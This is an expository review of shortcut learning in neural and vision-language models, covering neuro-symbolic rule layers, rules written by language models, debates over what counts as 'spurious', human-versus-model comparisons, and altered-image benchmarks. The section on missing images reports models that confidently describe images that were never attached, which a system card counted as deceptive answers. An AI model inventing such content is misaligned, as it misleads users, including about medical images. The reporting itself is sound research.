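| Hybrid, feedback on symbols | 100.0% | 91.3% | 95.0% |

The hybrid did better in the shifted tests, and feedback on symbols helped it further. Yet without feedback it got only 53.0% of the grey-cube class right, even though it listed shape and colour separately. A trained neural network assigned the class from those properties, and it learned to use the colour. A system can list a cue separately and still rely on it if it learns its rules from the same data.

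The corrected result also required a lot of human knowledge. The part that listed the properties had been trained on labelled objects. Stammer and colleagues also simulated the users, supplying the true class rules as feedback. Someone who already knew those rules could have programmed them directly.

A more realistic experiment used one general correction, "never use grey", which left the list of concepts unchanged but penalised the classifier for using the grey entry. Accuracy on the grey-cube class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The three classes have equally many test pictures, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results varied considerably between runs, but they suggest that even a readable correction can reduce accuracy on other classes.

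Both studies are now old, and their scenes contain only a few kinds of object. Researchers have since made it easier to add rules to a network and to teach it concepts. *Semantic probabilistic layers*, introduced in 2022, can sit on top of a neural network. They set the probability of every rule-breaking output to zero and rescale the other probabilities. In September 2026, Galván-López and colleagues reduced the need for concept labels. In a version of the digit-addition task, their system learned from sums and one labelled picture of each digit. It read 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for a related method that did not use the labelled pictures. Belle and Marcus also point to AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind systems that combine language models with symbolic proof tools.

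### Who writes the rules?

Writing rules by hand can take a great deal of work. The largest attempt to do so for common sense is CYC, which Doug Lenat launched in 1984. Marcus puts the effort at thousands of person-years and, although he favours symbolic methods, concedes that "the payoff has not been compelling".

Some prominent researchers object to the approach itself. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told *Nature* that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Sutton argues, in what is known as the "bitter lesson", that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken systems built on human knowledge. The same article reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. DeepProbLog and semantic loss are evidence against the strongest reading of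 LeCun's objection, since both train neural networks by gradient descent. Sutton's objection is harder to answer with small demonstrations, because it concerns what happens as data and computing power grow.

Advocates can now reply that language models could write the rules. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (October 2026) on 18 tasks, including digit addition, driving decisions and sudoku. They gave a language model a description of each task and a complete list of the variables and their meanings. The model wrote the constraints as a logical formula or as code that generates one, and could correct syntax errors. They then compiled the formula into a semantic probabilistic layer and trained a hybrid system with it.

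They graded each formula by comparing the combinations of values it allows with those the expert's formula allows. *Precision* is the share of the model's combinations that the expert's formula also allows. *Recall* is the share of the expert's combinations that the model's formula also allows. The F1 score combines the two.

A rule can score highly and still contain a serious mistake. One of their illustrations is the rule "if the light is green and the road is clear, go forward", which allows seven of the eight possible combinations. If a language model left out the clear road and wrote "if the light is green, go forward", its rule would allow six combinations, all of which the correct rule also allows, so precision would be 100%, recall 86% and F1 0.92. But in the missing combination, the light is green, the road is blocked and the car stays where it is, and a system with a layer that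 strictly enforces the incorrect rule could never choose that combination.

The quality of the formulas varied widely between models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had an average F1 score of 0.79 on the 18 tasks across different prompts and output formats, while Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.04. On two other benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.96 for logic puzzles but 0.32 for combinatorial problems.

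With the best combination of prompt and format, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks. In 16 of them, the formula allowed exactly the same combinations as the expert's. The hybrid systems' F1 scores, which measure how well they predicted the right outputs, averaged less than 0.03 below those of systems trained with the expert formulas. Wrong rules don't explain most of that gap, because some of the largest drops occurred where the two formulas were logically equivalent. Smaller models were less reliable. Qwen3-8B failed to provide a working system on 7 tasks, and on another it wrote a formula that kept only 2% of the valid combinations.

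These results substantially weaken the cost objection for tasks whose rules people can describe. Someone still has to know the rules, and fuller descriptions of them raised the average F1 score across all models from 0.33 to 0.46. The study tested only open-weight models, so it may understate what the strongest models can do. But many of the tasks come from established datasets whose rules are simple and public. It could be much harder to describe what makes a bird a waterbird in terms that a network can recognise without using the water.

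Bortolotti and colleagues supplied the variables, so their experiment does not show that a language model can choose the right concepts. They leave the automatic choice of symbols to future work. Belle and Marcus cite research by Athalye and colleagues (2024) that goes further toward this goal, using pretrained vision-language models to build symbolic models of an environment.

Recent general-purpose models can also create their own symbols while solving a problem. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) discusses the OpenAI model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar interactive environments. According to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of these environments, including the current level, the lengths of mechanisms and the effects of controls. It scored 63%, or 99% with a different software interface. Marcus called this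 "extraordinarily vindicating" but said that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. The result supports the claim that explicit symbols are useful for reasoning, but weakens the claim that designers must supply them, since Astra devised its own for environments it had not seen before.

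## The view that the charge is overstated

Some researchers think it is often unfair to treat a model's reliance on a background or another familiar association as an error, which is the premise of the remedies described so far. They point out that context is real evidence and that people use it too. They also blame some failures on the tests, and argue that a process that reliably reaches right answers may count as reasoning however the model learned it.

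### Context as evidence

An animal in a pasture is more likely to be a cow than a camel, so a classifier that ignored the grass would discard useful information. The hypothetical set of 1,000 bird pictures shows what such information is worth. A land background alone makes the odds of a waterbird 1 to 19. Let $L$ be how many times likelier the bird's appearance is if it is a waterbird. If appearance doesn't depend on the background for either type of bird, Bayes' rule gives

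$$\text{odds of a waterbird, given land} = \frac{1}{19}\times L.$$

With $L = 10$, the bird looks like a waterbird, but the probability that it is one is only 34%. With $L = 100$, the probability is 84%.

Even the best use of the background therefore causes errors on mismatched pictures. Suppose a model could classify 94% of birds correctly from appearance alone, and the strength of this evidence followed a bell curve for each type of bird. Using Bayes' rule to add the evidence from the background would raise average accuracy to 98% but lower accuracy on mismatched pictures to 73%. A network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds came within about two points of both figures. The match may be partly luck, because the real dataset contains more landbirds than waterbirds, but it shows that a low worst-group score can come from sensible use of evidence. *Spurious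 Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, which implies that spurious correlations can improve in-distribution performance.

The odds of 1 to 19 are right only where 95% of birds appear on their usual background, a figure that Sagawa and colleagues chose when they built the dataset. At a reserve where ducks graze on the banks, a model that used those odds would make needless mistakes. Correlations that exist in the world raise the same problem. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) notes that neighbouring objects usually belong to the same class, so context helps on average but hurts on the exceptions. Rescuers need to find those exceptions, such as the one collapsed house on an intact street. Under Bayes' rule, context should matter most when the object is hard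 to identify, so the rule does little to excuse a model that misclassifies a clearly visible cow on a beach.

### Four standards for "spurious"

Researchers do not agree on when the use of context becomes a fault. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. The height of the tides, for instance, is correlated with the brightness of the night because the moon's phase affects both. That correlation is spurious, yet someone could use it to predict the tides fairly well. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 of them, or 4%, relied on a causal definition. Most judged a correlation by its effects or its fit with the researchers' aims, using one or more of four standards:

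| Standard | Share of papers | Correlations a model should use | What the standard leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 44% | Those that hold in unseen data | Which unseen data matter |
| Relevance | 36% | Those relevant to the task | What exactly the task is |
| Harm | 28% | Those that are not socially or ethically harmful | Which harms to avoid |
| Human likeness | 18% | Those a person would use | Which people, and whether to copy them |

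None of these standards can settle whether a correlation is spurious without a further choice. Every correlation fails in some conceivable dataset, so requiring correlations to hold everywhere would make all of them spurious. Relevance can depend on the list of permitted labels. One ImageNet photograph labelled "tench" shows an angler holding the fish, and the angler is irrelevant only because the dataset allows one label per image and has none for anglers. The standards can also conflict. Most nurses are women, so an image generator that draws nurses as women reflects a stable fact, but it also reinforces a stereotype. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness seems to be "in the eye of the beholder".

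This makes the charge relative to a purpose, but once a developer has stated the purpose, whether a correlation serves it is a factual question. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia model, studied by Zech and colleagues, that learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on patients during X-rays. The token's position varied between hospitals, so it helped to predict how common the disease was. The token has no bearing on the state of the lungs, and relying on it may mislead the model at a new hospital. No doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone. This shortcut fails all four standards, so the dispute over the word matters mainly in cases like that of the nurses.

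### How far people rely on context

People also make mistakes when an object appears in the wrong place. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, measured this by pasting objects into scenes. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, compared the human results with those of their own network, CRTNet. Participants saw a box marking the object's position, then the picture for 200 milliseconds, and typed a word for the object. CRTNet processes the object and its surroundings separately, and gives the surroundings more weight when its confidence about the object is low. In the table, small objects span about 2 degrees of the visual field and large ones 7 to 9.

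| Surroundings | People, small objects | CRTNet, small objects | People, large objects | CRTNet, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 66.8% | 78.4% | 88.7% | 92.9% |
| Pasted into a fitting scene | 48.6% | 81.4% | 70.7% | 87.7% |
| Pasted into an unfitting scene | 22.3% | 41.2% | 59.0% | 66.4% |
| Minimal surroundings | 38.9% | 56.7% | 77.4% | 83.0% |

People named only 22.3% of small objects in mismatched scenes, compared with 38.9% in minimal surroundings. If a model produced those figures, many researchers would say it had learned a shortcut.

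Pasting did some of the damage, though, since people also did worse when the new scene suited the object. Comparing fitting scenes with unfitting ones is cleaner, because both involve pasting. By that measure, people's accuracy fell 26 points on small objects and 12 on large ones, while CRTNet's fell 40 and 21. Both relied on context, but the network relied on it more. *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (Zhu, Xie and Yuille, 2016) had earlier reported a similar difference. Networks trained on backgrounds alone beat people by a large margin when both saw only the background, while people did better when both saw only the object.

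The 200-millisecond limit matters too. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed rotated objects without any background to people and models, and asked them to choose between two names. People were right 98.9% of the time with unlimited viewing, 88.4% after 150 milliseconds and 69.8% after 40. Five vision networks averaged 67.1%, close to people's score after 40 milliseconds, although the networks were almost perfect on upright objects.

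Their mistakes were different, however. Ollikka and colleagues compared them using *error consistency*,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}},$$

where two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of pictures by chance, so agreement on 79% would give a $\kappa$ of 0.5. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with those of people. Equal accuracy therefore did not mean that people and networks found the same pictures hard.

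Ollikka and colleagues picked nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network failed on them, which put the models at a disadvantage. On the remaining rotated pictures, people still scored close to 100% and the best of the five networks scored 82%. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024, scored 97.7% on all the rotated pictures, so even then not all vision models had this weakness.

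### Performance and competence

Whether such comparisons are fair is the subject of Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they stare longer at objects that float without support, which suggests that they do expect things to fall and merely lack the motor control to hold on. Firestone thinks comparisons with machines need the same care, and suggests three ways to provide it:

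- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a network call a cat a dog while people notice nothing. When Elsayed and colleagues required the changes to fool networks that saw through a simulated retina, the altered cat also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks label certain noise patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the networks' labels agreed with them more often than chance would predict.
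- **Adapt the task to each.** People's accuracy drops suddenly when a patch of a picture shrinks below a critical size, while that of networks seemed to decline gradually. Networks showed the sudden drop too once researchers selected patches to suit them.

Unequal conditions have also distorted comparisons in language. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a test of grammar in deeply nested sentences on which people beat language models. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf accept that models can be right for the wrong reasons, but add that they can be "wrong for the wrong reasons" too.

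Fair conditions can also confirm a difference. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on such problems, and all stayed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Neither eyesight nor the choice of labels could explain this. Kim and colleagues attributed the failure to a fundamental limit of feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction only. But in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue from a later case study that visual reasoning might not need feedback. The failure may therefore have been specific to the networks that Kim and colleagues trained.

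Hidden competence is also a limited defence in practice. A driving system that can recognise a red light but does not stop for it is still dangerous. If the competence is there, the problem is that the model doesn't use it, which last-layer retraining and changes to attention try to fix.

### Faults in the test

Some apparent failures come from flawed questions. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, had to remove items such as "What color is the green tiger in the image?" Anyone can answer that question without the picture, so a model that answers "green" has not made a mistake.

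Altering a test to remove a familiar cue can also add an unrelated difficulty. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, accuracy fell, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf note that people also have to keep track of positions, but can look back at the alphabet as they work.

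Flawed questions weaken the evidence on both sides, since a question that gives away its answer inflates the scores that sceptics might cite as evidence of ability. Researchers can remove such questions and see whether the failures persist. Lin and colleagues had five people check the questions and pictures, which left 4,698 questions about counter-intuitive scenes such as a burning ice cube. People answered 96% correctly, compared with about 60% for the best model tested. Poorly written questions are unlikely to explain a gap that large, because people had little trouble answering the same questions.

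### Whether imitation can be reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer can reason. Developers train these models on worked solutions, then reward good reasoning or correct results. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can try an approach, find an error and try another. Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and say that it can be purely behavioural. By that definition, a model that imitates the process well enough to solve new problems is reasoning, even if it does not understand the concepts. They add that people also learn many methods by copying others and use them without grasping the principles.

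Millière and Rathkopf make a similar distinction. In their view, a model can add if it has a general method for addition, even one that no human uses, but not if it only looks up memorised sums, because it fails on sums it has not stored.

Felin and Holweg object that people reason from causal beliefs about what can happen in the world, whereas language models only relate inputs to outputs. A model may then treat two problems as alike even though they have different causes and need different answers. Kempt and Lavie concede that the models are brittle, that they lack common sense and a connection to the world, and that one wrong step can spoil later ones. But they say that if models became as reliable as causal reasoners, the distinction between them might no longer explain much.

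The argument therefore depends on how reliable the models are, and under what conditions. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition by Harding and Sharadin, on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under appropriate conditions when it "tries", and its success is not a coincidence. A model that relies on a shortcut does not meet that standard if the appropriate conditions include cases where the cue does not predict the answer. Kempt and Lavie's argument is a good reason to stop requiring models to reason as people do, but not to excuse a model that fails when a familiar cue becomes misleading.

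### What would count against this view

The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be model errors that follow the spurious cue on inputs that people handle correctly. The comparison would need to give people and models the same pictures, instructions and answer options, and a comparable chance to think. It may be fair to show people each picture only briefly if the model processes it in a single pass. If the model can write out its reasoning, people should be able to take their time.

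The wrong answers would also have to match the cue more often than guessing would produce, because scattered errors might only mean that the images were hard. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports this pattern for many vision-language models and several kinds of altered image. The models could generally answer the same questions about the original images, but on the altered ones their errors tended to follow what is normally true. Alzahrani and colleagues' counting test showed the same pattern on altered images that people handled well.

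## Do vision models answer from what the picture shows?

Researchers first studied this question in image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. They changed an object's surface or the scene around it and checked whether the label changed too. Vision-language models also receive a question in words, and can sometimes answer it from the wording and general knowledge without using the image.

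### Classifiers in unfamiliar settings

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one place, so a classifier can learn which animals tend to appear against which background. The classifier mislabeled 19% of new photographs from cameras used in training and 41% of those from other cameras. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at new cameras, so the background was probably not the only problem. Lighting and viewing angle also differ from place to place.

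In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut out objects from nine broad categories and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In the worst case, when they chose the most misleading background for each object, classifiers mislabeled up to 88% of the objects. More accurate classifiers tended to depend less on backgrounds.

Hospital X-rays contain a less visible kind of background. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of images from one system and 1.2% from the other. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Sorting patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network reached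 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 at a third. It had evidently learned something about the disease, but its score at the first two overstated how much. Networks could also identify which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, helped by marks such as the metal token mentioned earlier.

The best-known experiment on objects themselves tested whether models recognize them by shape or by texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of a standard ResNet50's.

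Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that conclusion. Pictures with conflicting cues show which cue a network prefers, but not how much it relies on each. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured the effect on people and networks. In this test, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, and newer architectures and training methods reduced that reliance substantially. The pattern also varied by field, with medical models relying more on colour and satellite-image models more on texture. The texture experiment is still good evidence that people and the networks it tested resolve conflicting cues differently, but it no longer supports the general claim that such networks recognise objects by texture.

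### Familiar objects with one part changed

Vision-language models can name a familiar object and still miss what is unusual about it. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) introduced the VLMBias benchmark to measure this. They first checked that five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) knew the subjects, and every model answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. They then altered the images and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

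| Subject | Alteration | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Logos | Different number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | Half the images altered to reverse the answer | 50.9% |

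Average accuracy over the seven subjects was 17.05%, and 75.70% of answers matched the familiar fact or, in the grids, the surrounding pattern. The average somewhat overstates the models' performance, because the illusion questions have only two possible answers and half of those images were unaltered. Without the illusions, it would be 11.4%. On the altered illusions, the models were right 23.7% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 25.1% of the time when asked directly whether an altered image showed the familiar version, for example "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Scores this far below chance mean that the models were biased towards the wrong answer.

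Vo and colleagues tested the effect of an object's surroundings by altering the images. In photographs, they kept only the target object, and in drawn images, they removed or substantially changed the background. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%. The share of familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%, but only about half of that drop became correct answers, as other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. The surroundings had made models more likely to give the familiar answer, but many models also had trouble counting without them.

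Writing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas" on a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points. This suggests that knowledge learned from text contributes to the errors. Vo and colleagues also trained probes on the models' vision encoders, the parts that turn an image into numbers for the language model. The probes reached 95.26% accuracy on the leg-counting task. This makes it less likely that the encoders failed to capture the extra leg, though it doesn't show that the models used the information.

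Accuracy barely rose when prompts told models to double-check, told them to rely only on the image, or included examples of other altered animals. On a subset of questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the model's reasoning got longer, then declined. Long reasoning may not have caused the decline, since harder questions could also prompt longer reasoning. o3 wrote no reasoning for 36.1% of the questions.

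Some VLMBias images were hard for people too. Under time limits, people scored from about 45% to about 96%, so VLMBias alone cannot show that every model failure would be obvious to a person. The later counting test by Alzahrani and colleagues provides better evidence of this, because people found nearly all of its images easy.

### Whether a closer look helps

If models fail because the changed part is small or hard to find, showing it more clearly should help. *Seeing What Is Actually There* tested this in 2026 with the benchmark PriVE-Bench, which pairs ordinary images with altered ones in five areas: missing object parts, counting, fashion logos, common objects and brain scans. In the brain scans, the tumour region comes from a different type of scan than the surrounding tissue, and the model has to detect the mismatch.

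The study also gave the models crops and enlarged views of the relevant region. The table shows results for five of the eight models, using whichever of the two aids worked better for each.

| Model | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, altered images | Familiar answers, altered images | Change in accuracy with the better aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | +4.5 points |
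| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | +11.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | −2.2 points |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | −5.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | −0.7 points |

Nearly all the errors on altered images were familiar answers, as in VLMBias. A closer view helped the two closed models but not most of the open-weight ones. Most of the gap remained for the closed models, even though the regions were chosen using the known location of the change. A system working by itself would have to find those regions. For counting, neither aid raised average accuracy across the models.

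Showing both images side by side was more useful for most models. It raised GPT-5's accuracy by 7.8 points and Gemma-3-27B's by 11.4. But few users would have an ordinary version of the same picture for comparison.

PriVE-Bench is a deliberately severe test because its main prompts mentioned the usual fact before asking about the image. Its percentages probably exaggerate how often these models would fail on a plain question. However, VLMBias used neutral prompts and still found a large effect, so mentioning the usual fact is not the sole cause. The PriVE-Bench results are also for models released in 2025, so they don't establish how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

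### Answers about images that do not exist

Removing the image is a simpler test than altering it, because any visual detail in the answer must then be invented rather than misread. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions in 20 categories and sent them to models without images. They call an answer a *mirage* if it treats the missing image as present and expresses no doubt.

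When asked about images that were missing, the tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described them as if they were there more than 60% of the time on average. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd. For most models, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt included a common instruction telling them to base their statements on the visual evidence.

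Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching an image. Diseases, including heart attack and melanoma, were much more common answers than "normal" results and refusals combined. They told the model that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which may have made it more likely to name a disease. But a failed upload could create the same situation in practice, and the person reading the answer would have no warning.

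How often models notice a missing image depends heavily on how researchers ask. Asadi and colleagues sent their questions through the companies' APIs. In the ordinary chat products, models noticed more often, but telling them that there was one attachment largely undid this improvement.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a much lower rate. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and classified 9% of the answers from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for the older o3. It had trained the newer model on tasks with missing images and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The two studies used different questions and grading, and Asadi and colleagues counted any answer as a mirage unless it expressed doubt or mentioned the missing image. Training can greatly reduce the behaviour in conditions like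 those of the training, but the rate above 60% shows that this improvement does not necessarily carry over to other conditions.

### How much accuracy survives without images

A model that is given no image can invent one and still answer correctly. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was near the top of that range on medical ones.

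This ratio takes no account of guessing. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that was 70% accurate with images and tossed a coin without them would keep 50/70, or 71%, of its accuracy while using no clue in the text. A fairer measure subtracts the chance rate $c$ from both accuracies:

$$\text{share kept above chance} = \frac{a_{\text{without}} - c}{a_{\text{with}} - c}.$$

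Asadi and colleagues published the numbers needed for this calculation, covering three models and three benchmarks. MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) have five options per question, and MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) has four.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Simple ratio | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
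| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
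| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

Without images, the models kept an average of about 47% of their accuracy above chance. That is a lot for tests of visual understanding, but much less than 70–80%. Asadi and colleagues also write that, in every case, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. By these counts, however, images added more accuracy than Gemini 3 Pro had without them on the two medical and biological benchmarks. The counts come from the filtering experiment described below and may reflect separate runs.

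Models can also answer some questions legitimately without the image. Many MedXpertQA-MM questions include a patient's history, which a doctor could use to narrow down the diagnosis before looking at a scan. Other correct answers probably come from the benchmarks' wording or from test questions that leaked into the training data. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks where Asadi and colleagues tried it. Their standard prompts for several benchmarks included the name.

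The wording of ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, reveals enough for a model to answer many of the questions without the images. Researchers trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions, with the images removed. On the held-out test, still without images, it beat every frontier model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

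The result means that a high score on the benchmark no longer shows that a model can read X-rays. It is weaker evidence about the other models. Unlike the radiologists, the small model was trained on 100,000 questions written in the same way as the test. As with the language models trained on hypotheses alone, its success doesn't show that models given the full input use the same shortcut.

### Guessing and pretending

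Test designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when they told it to guess. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, scores were lower with the guessing instruction in 23, higher in 5, and the same in 2.

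Asadi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model works in two different ways. When it answers as if the image existed, it may pick up patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess. At least for GPT-5.1, there is good evidence that asking the model to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer from text. The explanation is less certain, because an instruction to guess might also make a model reason less or answer more cautiously, and the comparison covers only one model and one wording. Asadi and colleagues describe their explanation as an inference that needs testing.

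### What the filtered benchmarks measure

Asadi and colleagues introduced a filter called B-Clean to remove questions that don't require the images. Every model being compared first answers the whole benchmark without images. The filter then deletes each question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with images.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
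|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The filter removes many sound questions by accident. If three models guess independently among five options, the probability that at least one is right is

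$$1-\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^3 = 48.8\%.$$

If the models guessed at random, the filter would remove about 49% of the questions from a perfect five-option benchmark, meaning one with no clues in its text. With four options, it would remove 58%. The filter removed 74–77%, so the models did better than chance, but that rate is not the proportion of defective questions. Adding more models would make the problem worse, since with ten random guessers the filter would remove 89% of a perfect five-option benchmark.

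GPT-5.1's filtered score on MicroVQA is 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Some reliance on text could explain this. The filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so if the model relies on the same misleading words when the image is present, it will repeat its mistakes. A model that ignored images completely and always gave the same answer to the same question would score zero. However, the numbers are small. The model got 37 of 240 questions right, while random guessing would get 48 right on average and would score that low about 5% of the time.

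Asadi and colleagues say that filtered scores are relative and apply only to the models used in the filtering. Even the relative results are less dramatic than they look, because the only change in rankings was that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two benchmarks. After filtering, about five questions separated them on MMMU-Pro and about ten on MedXpertQA-MM.

The MMMU-Pro scores are good evidence that models use images. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.2% right on questions that no model had answered correctly without the picture, where guessing would give 25%. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images. Their results suggest that how much images contribute varies widely between subjects, and that they contribute much more on MMMU-Pro than on MicroVQA.

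A filter could discard fewer sound questions by testing each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and removing only those that a model always gets right. A model that guesses among five options has a 0.03% chance of being right five times in a row.

### Signs inside the model

A mirage is harder to recognise when the image is present, because the answer could come from either the image or the text. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, for signs of which source the answer came from.

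They first needed examples of each kind. If a model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, they labelled its answer to the full question "mirage-like". If the model answered that it could not tell when the image was removed, they labelled its answer to the full question "non-mirage-like". They then reworded questions slightly until the same image produced one answer of each type. This reduced the risk that a probe would merely learn which topics usually lead to mirages.

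On VQA-RAD, simple linear probes predicted the label from Ovis's activity with 75% accuracy and from Qwen's with 72%. A classifier using only the wording of the responses reached 62% and 59%. Using the difference between the activity with and without the image raised the probes' accuracy to 97% and 96%.

The higher figures are less impressive than they seem, because the label depends on whether the responses with and without the image match. A probe that compares the two runs therefore sees some of the information that determines the label. The labels are also only a proxy for whether a model used the image, since it may use the image and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

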